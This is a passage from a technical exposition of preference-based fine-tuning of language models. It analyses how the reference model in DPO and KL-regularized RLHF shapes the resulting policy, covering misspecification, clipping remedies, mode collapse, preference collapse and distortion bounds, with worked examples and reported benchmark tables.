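$$\pi_\theta(a_1,a_2,a_3)=\frac{(e^\theta,\;e^{-\theta},\;1)}{e^\theta+e^{-\theta}+1}.$$

The reference policy is uniform, which corresponds to $\theta=0$. Raising $\theta$ makes $a_1$ more likely and $a_2$ less likely, and the probability of $a_3$ always stays between theirs. The rewards require both $a_1$ and $a_2$ to be more likely than $a_3$, which no policy in this class can achieve.

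If nearly all comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$, they show that the reward of $a_1$ is higher by 1. DPO matches this gap by setting $\theta=1/\beta$, which also lowers the probability of $a_2$, the best response. The table gives the results for $\beta=1$, calculated from the formulas.

| Policy | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | Average reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
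| DPO, mostly $a_1$ against $a_3$ | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, mostly $a_1$ against $a_2$ | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, mostly $a_2$ against $a_3$ | 2% | 87% | 12% | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Best policy in the class for the RLHF objective | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

When comparisons between $a_1$ and $a_3$ dominate, the policy reverses people's preference for $a_2$ over $a_1$, and its average reward falls below the reference's. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model and an exact optimizer can never produce a policy with a lower average reward than the reference. The reference belongs to the policy class and incurs no penalty, so the best policy's average reward minus its penalty is at least the reference's average reward.

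The example rules out several simpler explanations for the failure. The data are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the optimizer finds the true minimum, and the reference gives every response a substantial probability. But Gopalan and colleagues had to choose an extreme policy class and extreme sampling frequencies to produce the failure. The example proves that DPO can make a policy worse, but not how often this happens in a model with billions of parameters.

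### Extra variables for the inexpressible part

Gopalan and colleagues' fix, called AuxDPO, depends on the fact that a restricted policy cannot use everything in the reward. When the penalty is strong, the best policy stays close to the reference, and it depends on the reward only through the averages

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big],$$

averaged over prompts as well. These measure how the expected reward changes as each parameter moves. If we add to the reward a function $\delta(x,y)$ for which the corresponding averages are zero, the best policy does not change, to a first approximation.

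AuxDPO adds such a $\delta$ to the implicit reward in the DPO loss and learns it along with the policy. $\delta$ has a separate learned value for each answer in the dataset, and a penalty pushes the averages of $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ toward zero. These values can then account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, which would otherwise distort the policy's parameters. Developers discard $\delta$ after training.

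In the three-response example, the condition requires $\delta$ to be the same for $a_1$ and $a_2$. Their reward difference of $-1$ must then come from the policy, which gives $\theta=-1/(2\beta)$ regardless of the sampling frequencies, provided the comparisons connect all three responses. At $\beta=1$, the policy produces $a_2$ 51% of the time. This is better than the reference but below the optimum of 66%, because the approximation behind AuxDPO assumes a stronger penalty.

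Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained the model either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on comparisons between right and wrong answers to other MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives accuracy in percent. DPOP is another modified version of DPO.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
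|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

In a separate test of whether models rank a chosen response above a rejected one, AuxDPO beat DPO for all three models on both benchmarks, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one of the twelve settings. We would expect these gains if misspecification caused many of DPO's errors. They do not prove that it did, because the free number that AuxDPO adds for every answer could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing mistaken labels.

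### References that favour the rejected answer

The projection problem disappears if the policy class is rich enough. Even then, a correct implicit reward doesn't guarantee that the policy gives the answers people prefer more often than the others. In the earlier example of a popular wrong answer, people choose the correct answer in 75% of comparisons, but the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ gives it only 43% of the time because the reference gives it only 20% of the time.

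Yang and colleagues state the general condition. Write $\Delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w|x)-\log\pi(y_l|x)$ for a policy's margin in favour of the chosen answer, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference's margin. The optimal policy has a margin of $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta$, which is positive only if

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

For the popular error, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $-1.39$ and the reward difference is 1.10. The condition fails at $\beta=1$ and holds at $\beta=0.5$.

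DPO and RLHF can optimize the same objective even when this condition fails. Yang and colleagues call the condition an implicit assumption of DPO and claim that the two methods share an objective only when it holds for every pair in the data, but the derivation of the DPO loss never uses the sign of the margin. In the example, the loss is lowest at a margin of $-1.39+1.10=-0.29$, which gives the same 43% policy as RLHF. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF prefers the rejected answer in these cases, and they describe its policy as the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. When the condition fails for a pair, DPO and RLHF therefore still agree with each other, but neither matches people's ranking of that pair.

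Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a more useful argument about training in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. DPO's weight on a comparison depends on $\Delta_\pi-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so it shrinks as the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still favours the rejected answer. They call this *premature satisfaction*. In their example, $\beta=1$, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\pi$ has risen to $-1$. DPO's sigmoid weight is then 0.12, whereas a loss that ignored the reference would give the comparison a weight of 0.73. The weight never reaches zero, so the policy can still change its ranking, but a short training run may end before it does.

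Whether the reduction is premature depends on why the developer uses the reference model. If the goal is to maximize reward minus the KL penalty, DPO reduces the weight as it should. The reduction is a defect if the developer wants the policy to rank answers as people do and keeps the reference model only to stabilize training.

### Clipping the reference

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), changes one term. It replaces the reference's margin with zero whenever that margin is negative:

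$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\pi-\max\{0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)\big].$$

If the reference already favours the chosen answer, the loss is the same as DPO's. If not, HyPO treats the reference as neutral.

Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, constrained preference optimization (CPO), rewards the policy directly for favouring chosen answers. The resulting DPO loss has an additional required margin of $\gamma(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)+1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x))$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. As written, this margin grows exponentially with the length of the answers, so a value of $\gamma$ that suits short answers would be far too large for long ones.

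The other remedy, E-CPOC, requires the policy's margin to exceed a threshold $\gamma$ on every pair. After some simplification, its loss turns out to be a smooth version of HyPO that Yuan and colleagues also give. Both replace $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with

$$\gamma+\frac1\tau\log\big(1+e^{\tau(\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\gamma)}\big),$$

which approaches $\max\{\gamma,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\}$ as the sharpness $\tau$ increases. One paper reaches this formula by constraining RLHF and the other by repairing the training signal.

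For the popular error, with unlimited comparisons and $\beta=1$, HyPO's clipping raises the policy's rate of correct answers from 43% with DPO to 70%. HyPO drops the reference's margin in the 75% of comparisons where people chose the correct answer. It keeps the margin in the other 25%, where people chose the wrong answer, which is also more probable under the reference. The 70% comes from minimizing the combined loss over both groups.

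However, the implicit reward is now wrong. The new policy's log-ratios against the original reference imply that people would choose the correct answer 90% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. Clipping improves the policy's ranking by removing the property that made the implicit reward independent of the reference. Ordinary DPO is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to reuse the log-ratios as a reward model.

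Yuan and colleagues trained the same Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO, keeping all other settings identical. The policy gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one on 55.9% of test pairs with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO, so clipping helped but still left about 40% of pairs ranked wrongly. A GPT-4 judge preferred HyPO's responses to DPO's 55.9% of the time.

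The developers' main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two chat benchmarks, came from combining clipping with a reference model that had already been through preference training and an extra margin of 10 on every pair. In an ablation on the AlpacaEval benchmark with two Llama-3 models, the full method raised the average win rate by 8.9 percentage points over DPO, while clipping alone raised it by 4.7.

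CPO's improvement was smaller. Yang and colleagues report that, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval, after correcting for answer length, CPO's win rate was 26.6% and DPO's was 25.1%.

All these methods give the labels more weight than the reference model. Yuan and colleagues warn that when a label is wrong and the reference model ranks the responses correctly, HyPO trains more strongly on the wrong label than DPO would.

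### Two rankings in one model

A DPO model ranks answers both by implicit reward and by probability. Training adjusts the ranking by implicit reward, but the ranking by probability determines what the model tends to write. The two rankings can differ because probability also depends on the reference model, since $\beta\log\pi_\theta$ equals the implicit reward plus $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

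Rafailov and colleagues use this identity to interpret *beam search*, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step and looks for the most probable complete one. Applied to a DPO policy, it looks for an answer with a high sum of reward and $\beta$ times the reference's log-probability. Using five beams improved the win rate of Reddit summaries by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers take as a sign of over-optimizing an imperfect reward.

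Researchers were already studying the disagreement between the rankings in 2024. Yuan and colleagues credit papers by Chen and colleagues and by Meng and colleagues with identifying it. Yuan and colleagues also report that the rankings agreed only about half the time after DPO training. Meng and colleagues responded with SimPO, which drops the reference model and trains on the policy's log-probabilities divided by answer length.

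Under the DPO formula, a model can fit the comparisons without correcting the reference's ranking. Take $\beta=0.1$ and a pair of long answers for which the reference's margin is $-30$. The policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one only once the implicit reward gap exceeds 3, and by then the implicit reward already implies a 95% probability of the person's choice. At $\beta=0.01$, the gap only has to exceed 0.3, where that probability is 57%. A weaker penalty therefore makes corrections easier, but it also allows larger departures from the reference elsewhere.

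Other researchers tried to improve the reference. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, among others, for the finding that DPO performs better with a stronger or better-matched reference. Yuan and colleagues found that stronger references favoured the rejected answer less often, but even one trained with SimPO did so on about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs. In their ablation, removing the stronger reference from the full HyPO method lowered its average win rate by 4.1 points, which supports using both approaches.

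### Why implicit rewards fall during training

One might expect DPO to make chosen answers more probable and rejected ones less so. In practice, both often become less probable. Rafailov and colleagues trace this to the choice of reference. For answers sampled from the reference, the average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

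The average implicit reward of answers sampled from the reference is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. It is common to fine-tune the reference on the chosen answers, which *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends when the model that wrote the answers is unavailable. The chosen answers then resemble samples from the reference, so their implicit rewards should fall on average.

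Rafailov and colleagues observed this pattern with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries. When they first fine-tuned the model on the chosen summaries, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries declined during DPO, while the gap between them widened. Without this fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the chosen summaries' rewards stayed above zero.

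A decline can occur even when DPO reaches the exact optimum, so it isn't necessarily a failure. In the four-response example, suppose people compare pairs of responses sampled from the reference. Under the optimal policy, the average implicit reward is $-0.21$ for chosen responses and $-0.32$ for rejected ones. Both averages are negative because most pairs don't include the rare response *bb*, and the other three responses all lose probability to it.

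The probability could also shift to worse responses. Rafailov and colleagues note that when the reference model is fine-tuned on the chosen answers, DPO makes both the chosen and rejected answers in the data less likely and responses outside the data more likely, which could cause overfitting. The comparisons contain no direct evidence about the quality of those outside responses.

Later research found causes that don't depend on fine-tuning the reference. Gopalan and colleagues summarize work by Razin and colleagues (2024) and others showing that a single gradient step can lower the probability of the preferred response, an effect called *likelihood displacement*. They also give a more severe example with three responses, in which the best response can become less likely and a worse one more likely even at the exact minimum of the loss.

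## How a wrong reference shifts behaviour under a correct reward

With unlimited comparisons, DPO can learn the correct reward from a wrong reference, but its policy inherits the reference's error. Ordinary RLHF has the same weakness. Even with a perfect reward model and an exact optimizer, it produces the reference tilted by the reward, so a different reference gives a different policy.

### How far the policy can move

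Let $p$ be the reference a developer should have used and $\tilde p$ the one they did use, with optimal policies $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$. Suppose that $\log p(y)$ and $\log\tilde p(y)$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every answer $y$. Taking the logarithm of the tilting formula for both policies and subtracting gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\tilde\pi(y)}=\log\frac{p(y)}{\tilde p(y)}-\log\frac{Z}{\tilde Z}.$$

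The reward of $y$ cancels. The first term on the right is between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ by assumption. To bound the other term, note that $p(y)\le e^{\varepsilon}\tilde p(y)$ for every answer, so

$$Z=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\sum_y\tilde p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}=e^{\varepsilon}\tilde Z.$$

Swapping the references gives $\tilde Z\le e^{\varepsilon}Z$. The normalizing constants therefore add at most another $\varepsilon$, so the log-probabilities of the two policies differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ for any reward and any $\beta$.

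Some cases come very close to this limit. For the earlier question with a popular wrong answer, suppose one reference gives the wrong answer 80% of the time and another gives it 20% of the time. Each answer's probability differs by a factor of 4 between the references, so the bound allows it to differ by up to a factor of 16 between the policies. If $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1,000 times larger for the correct answer, the policies give the wrong answer 0.40% and 0.025% of the time, a factor of 15.9.

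When $\beta$ is small, such an error barely lowers the objective, and the same is true of incomplete training. The shortfall is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the optimum, so it is at most $2\beta\varepsilon$. In this example, that is less than 0.003 units of reward at $\beta=0.001$.

In text, small errors can add up because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. An error of at most $\delta$ per token allows $\varepsilon$ to reach $T\delta$ over $T$ tokens. With $\delta=0.01$ and 300 tokens, $\varepsilon$ can be 3, and the policies' probabilities for a response can differ by a factor of about 400. This requires nearly all the errors to have the same sign. Independent errors of that size, equally likely to be positive or negative, would typically add up to only 0.17. A reference that assigns slightly too much probability to formal wording throughout a response is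 closer to the worst case.

In the four-response example, suppose the reference gives *bb* a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.02, and the probability of *ba* rises by 0.018. The reward and $\beta=1$ stay the same.

| Response | Correct reference | Optimal policy | Wrong reference | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.400 | 0.385 |
| *ab* | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.400 | 0.385 |
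| *ba* | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.198 | 0.191 |
| *bb* | 0.020 | 0.290 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The reference's probability of *bb* falls by a factor of 10, and the policy's by a factor of 7.5. The policy's drop is smaller because the normalizing constant also falls, from 1.38 to 1.04. The smaller constant also raises the policy's probabilities of *aa* and *ab*, even though the reference's probabilities for them were correct. The average reward falls from 0.87 to 0.12.

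The bound is uninformative when the log-probabilities can differ by an arbitrarily large amount, as they do for two Gaussians with different standard deviations. For a Gaussian reference with standard deviation $s$, a linear reward with slope $g$ shifts the mean of the optimal policy by $s^2g/\beta$. If the reference has the correct mean but a tenth of the correct standard deviation, the policy's mean therefore shifts only a hundredth as far.

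*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this kind of error by fixing the reference's average actions, which earned 60% of the best performance, and varying only its spread. As the spread approached zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns fell. An overconfident reference can therefore slow or prevent learning even when its average actions are reasonable.

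### Errors that a weaker penalty can and cannot correct

A developer who suspects the reference might lower $\beta$. Whether this helps depends on the rewards of the affected answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate the penalty strength at which two answers become equally likely. Setting their odds to one in the tilting formula gives

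$$\beta=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

Below this value, the better answer is more likely, even if the reference favours the other one. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, two groups of answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. The formula predicts a switch at $\beta\approx0.13$, and the preferred group changed between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$.

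In the four-response example, *aa* and *bb* are equally likely at $\beta=1$ with the correct reference and at $\beta=0.57$ with the wrong one. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.57 therefore brings *bb* back to about 29%. It does not correct the odds of *ba* to *aa*, which remain 0.495 instead of 0.45. These two responses have equal rewards, so the reward multiplies their odds by $e^{0/\beta}=1$ at every $\beta$.

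Switching to another divergence does not solve this problem. Consider penalties of the form $\beta\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ with a strictly convex function $f$, a family that includes the KL divergence in both directions. Every answer that the optimal policy produces satisfies

$$r(y)-\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)=\lambda,$$

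where $\lambda$ is the same for all answers. Two such answers with equal rewards must have the same ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so their odds stay the same as under the reference.

### One kind of good answer or several

GX-Chen and colleagues use these odds to examine whether the exact optimum is diverse. They call it multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and find that common settings often prevent this.

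When rewards vary, a weak penalty concentrates the policy on the best answer. If the reference gives two answers equal probability, a reward advantage of 0.1 at $\beta=0.001$ makes the better one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus of the same strength has the same effect. When all correct answers have the same reward, as is usual in mathematics training, the policy keeps the reference's odds between them, so a rare correct method stays rare relative to a common one.

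*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimal policy gives every answer a positive probability whenever the reference does. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

To test the effect of equal rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one run, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

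The direction of this collapse fits their theory, but the formula does not imply that the collapse should be complete. If the base model wrote 1 in 70% of its valid answers, the exact optimum would too. But at $\beta=0.001$, a policy that always wrote 1 would score only 0.0004 below the optimum, so the objective would do little to keep the share at 70%.

The training process can supply the rest of the collapse. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score $\theta_i$ for each answer and makes its probability $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The gradient of the average reward $\bar r$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is $\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)$. For two correct answers with reward 1, following this gradient changes their log-odds at a rate proportional to

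$$(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-\bar r).$$

The odds of the more common answer over the less common one keep rising as long as the policy still makes mistakes. The KL penalty pulls these odds back toward the reference's, but only weakly when $\beta$ is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward and says that the KL penalty only opposes the resulting pressure. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's probability of that outcome, which removes the advantage of common outcomes and makes probabilities proportional to rewards.

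GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward to cancel the reference. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks a good answer $z$ that the reference considers likely. It then replaces the reward of every answer above a quality threshold with

$$r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

Tilting the reference by this reward cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so all good answers become equally likely. A reward can also be designed for other target distributions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses one that raises the log-probabilities of answers the reference makes too unlikely and lowers those of answers it makes too likely, so that tilting produces exactly the desired distribution. Such a reward can correct a wrong reference, but writing it requires knowing the desired distribution.

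In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and kept the correct format. The results were less clear for open-ended chat with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the separate reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds of answer. MARA was added to the RLOO training algorithm.

| Method | Training reward | Separate reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
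|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL direction | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, opposite KL direction | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA did not recover the semantic diversity that the base model lost in training. In drug design, it found on average 4–12% more high-scoring molecules than the existing method, with similar structural variety.

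MARA's target makes all good texts equally likely, so, like a uniform baseline, it favours methods that can be worded in a larger number of acceptable ways. This is a problem for essays and proofs, but not for single digits.

### Divided preferences

When people disagree, a policy can misrepresent their preferences even if the reward predicts their choices perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* calls the extreme form *preference collapse*, in which the policy gives almost no weight to minority preferences.

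Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference gives A 99 times as often as B. At $\beta=1$, the policy's odds of A to B are $99\times1.5$ to 1, so it gives B only 0.7% of the time, although 40% of people prefer it. If the reference instead favours B by 99 to 1, the policy gives A, the majority's choice, only 1.5% of the time.

A weak penalty can cause collapse even when the reference treats both answers equally. If people split 51% to 49% between them, the policy gives the majority's answer 60% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 98% at $\beta=0.01$. The paper's remedy, the entropy bonus of strength one described earlier, removes the reference's influence and fixes the scale of the reward.

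To look for collapse in practice, the researchers generated two responses to each prompt. The reference usually gave one of the two almost all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length explain much of this imbalance. At a perplexity of 5, ten extra tokens make a response about ten million times less likely.

For the same reason, if two responses expressed the same opinion in 100 and 110 tokens, the test would record an overwhelming preference for the shorter one. Measuring the collapse of opinions therefore requires adding up the probabilities of all responses that express each opinion, or sampling many responses and counting the opinions in them.

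The main measure of success is the *preference matching divergence*, computed on the same pairs. It is the KL divergence of the policy's choice probabilities for the two responses from those of the reward model. Each experiment divided the reward by one of three constants before training. The table compares the usual KL penalty with the version of preference matching described earlier that uses a probability threshold. For preference matching, it shows the result with the best of three thresholds in each setting.

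| Model | Reward divided by | KL penalty | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

Preference matching helped in every setting. The paper's abstract gives the largest improvement for each model, 29% and 41%, and the smallest in the table is 13%. The remaining mismatch is still large. A divergence of 1.57 equals that of a policy that always chose a response to which the reward model gave a 21% chance. The measured entropy of the outputs also fell in every setting, even though the method rewards entropy. The researchers suggest that the method concentrates the policy on responses above the threshold.

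A formula from GX-Chen and colleagues shows what happens between the two approaches. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and an entropy bonus of strength $\eta$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}.$$

Preference matching is the case $\beta=0$, $\eta=1$. For the popular error, where 75% of people choose the correct answer and the reference gives it 20% of the time, setting $\beta=\eta=0.5$ produces the correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 43% under the KL penalty alone and 75% under preference matching. The entropy bonus multiplies errors in the reference's log-odds by $\beta/(\beta+\eta)$, but it also shrinks the reference's higher log-odds for fluent text by the same factor.

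### Average utility near the reference

Training can also aim to make the policy's answers as useful as possible to people on average, rather than to match the distribution of preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how close different training methods come to maximum average usefulness when people have different tastes.

In their model, each person assigns every answer a utility $u$ between 0 and 1, and chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(y_1)-u(y_2))\big)$. People choose their preferred answer more reliably when $\kappa$ is larger. RLHF fits one reward to everyone's choices. Even with unlimited data, this reward may rank answers differently from their average utility across people, in which case it is no longer correct in the sense used so far.

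Gölz and colleagues consider the *KL ball*, the set of all policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility available in the ball to the average utility of the policy the method chooses. The results also apply to KL penalties, because a penalized policy is optimal for its method within the ball whose radius is that policy's divergence from the reference.

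Their counterexample for RLHF has three answers. The version below uses $\kappa=4.6$, so a person chooses an answer with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1% of the time.

| Group | Utility of *a* | Utility of *b* | Utility of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

People choose *a* over *b* 70% of the time. But suppose almost every comparison in the data involves *c*. Answer *b* beats *c* 4.9% of the time, because of the minority, while *a* beats *c* 4.6% of the time. The fitted reward therefore ranks *b* slightly above *a*.

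This mistake is harmless if the policy can choose *c*, which has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. Suppose instead that the reference splits almost all its probability equally between *a* and *b*, making *c* too rare to matter. A KL divergence of $\log 2$ is then just enough to move all the probability to either *a* or *b*. RLHF moves nearly all of it to *b*, which has an average utility of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for *a*. The error is in the reward, but it matters here because the reference confines the policy to *a* and *b*.

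*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids fitting a single reward. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy in the ball. In the example, it chooses *a*. The general guarantee comes from bounding the sigmoid with straight lines. If $U$ is average utility and $P(y_1\succ y_2)$ is the share of people who choose $y_1$, then

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\kappa\big[L\,U(y_1)-\ell\,U(y_2)\big],\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12}{\kappa}.$$

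Draw $y_1$ from the Nash policy and $y_2$ from the policy with the highest average utility in the ball. The left-hand side is then at least zero on average, so the distortion is at most

$$\frac{L}{\ell}=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 2.3 at $\kappa=4.6$. The limit is the same for every reference, every ball and every way of choosing which answers people compare. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less if each person makes only one comparison. For large $\kappa$, the results are as follows.

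| Method | No KL limit | KL ball | KL ball, answers in a pair not drawn independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about $\kappa$ and a multiple of $\kappa^2$ | At least exponential in $\kappa$ | No upper limit |
| Nash learning | About $\kappa/2$ | About $\kappa/2$ | About $\kappa/2$ |

These are worst cases, and the one for RLHF is rather contrived. In the example with $\kappa=4.6$, the reference must give *c* a probability below about $10^{-66}$ for RLHF to put 97% of its probability on *b* and at most 1% on *c*. A particular long text can be that improbable, but a whole category of answers could hardly be. The exponential result also requires the compared answers to come from a distribution very different from the reference. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when those answers are sampled from the reference.

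A low distortion doesn't mean the reference is good, because distortion compares policies only within the ball. In the example, the reference makes *c* practically unavailable, which reduces the highest possible average utility from 0.96 to 0.21. Nash learning avoids the further drop to 0.04 but cannot undo the loss caused by the reference.

### Where the reference's odds are worth keeping

Inheriting the reference's odds is useful when the reward leaves out something the reference does well. A program that checks mathematical answers does not assess notation, clarity or whether the reasoning supports the result. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues aim for a distribution that removes incorrect answers and preserves the relative probabilities of correct ones. They blame the loss of diversity on training that concentrates on some parts of this distribution and neglects others.

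GX-Chen and colleagues instead blame the target distribution. They argue that the direction of the KL divergence matters less, because a sufficiently flexible policy can match a distribution with several modes using either direction. Their experiment with 1 and 2 gives some support to both views. The base model's preference for 1 helps explain why most runs settled on it, but if that preference was only moderate, those runs also failed to preserve the base model's odds.

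The choice of target matters most when the reward doesn't penalize a flaw. Suppose the reference can solve a problem with a sound proof or with a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer, and it writes the proof 99 times as often. A reward based only on the final answer scores both equally. The KL-penalized optimum keeps the odds at 99 to 1, whereas MARA's target gives both the same probability. If the reference instead writes the faulty argument 99 times as often, the KL-penalized optimum keeps those odds too, and MARA's target is better.

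The same reasoning applies to knowledge that fine-tuning is not meant to change. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning can increase a policy's reward on a new task without disturbing what it already knows. When every answer to a prompt has the same reward, the tilting formula shows that the optimal policy for that prompt is exactly the reference. Real training can still change the answers to such prompts because the same weights produce the answers to all prompts.

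A developer who can detect a flaw can offset the reference's odds by penalizing the flaw in the reward. At $\beta=0.01$, deducting 0.05 from the reward of faulty arguments is enough to overcome odds of 99 to 1 in their favour. Detecting a faulty argument is usually harder than checking the final answer.

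## Outputs the reference makes too rare or too likely

A reward can make an unlikely answer likely only if the reference model gives that answer nonzero probability. Likewise, in linearly solvable control, the controller can produce only outcomes that could also happen by chance. Dvijotham and Todorov add that the penalty for producing an outcome is larger the less likely it is under the passive dynamics. We can calculate this penalty for a language model.

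### The price of a rare answer

Suppose the reference gives an answer a probability of $\varepsilon$, and the answer's reward is higher by $\Delta$ than that of all the others. Tilting multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so the optimal policy gives it half the time when

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}=1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta=\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\approx\beta\log\frac1\varepsilon.$$

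With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and $\beta=0.1$, the answer needs a reward advantage of 1.38. If it were ten times rarer, it would need only 0.23 more. In the four-response example, *bb* would need a reward of 3.89 to reach a probability of 50%. Its actual reward is 3.00, which gives it a probability of 29%.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, prove a more general version for right-or-wrong rewards. Reaching a probability of $\rho$ instead of one half adds $\beta\log\big(\rho/(1-\rho)\big)$ to the required reward advantage. The one-in-a-million answer therefore needs an advantage of 1.84 to reach 99%.

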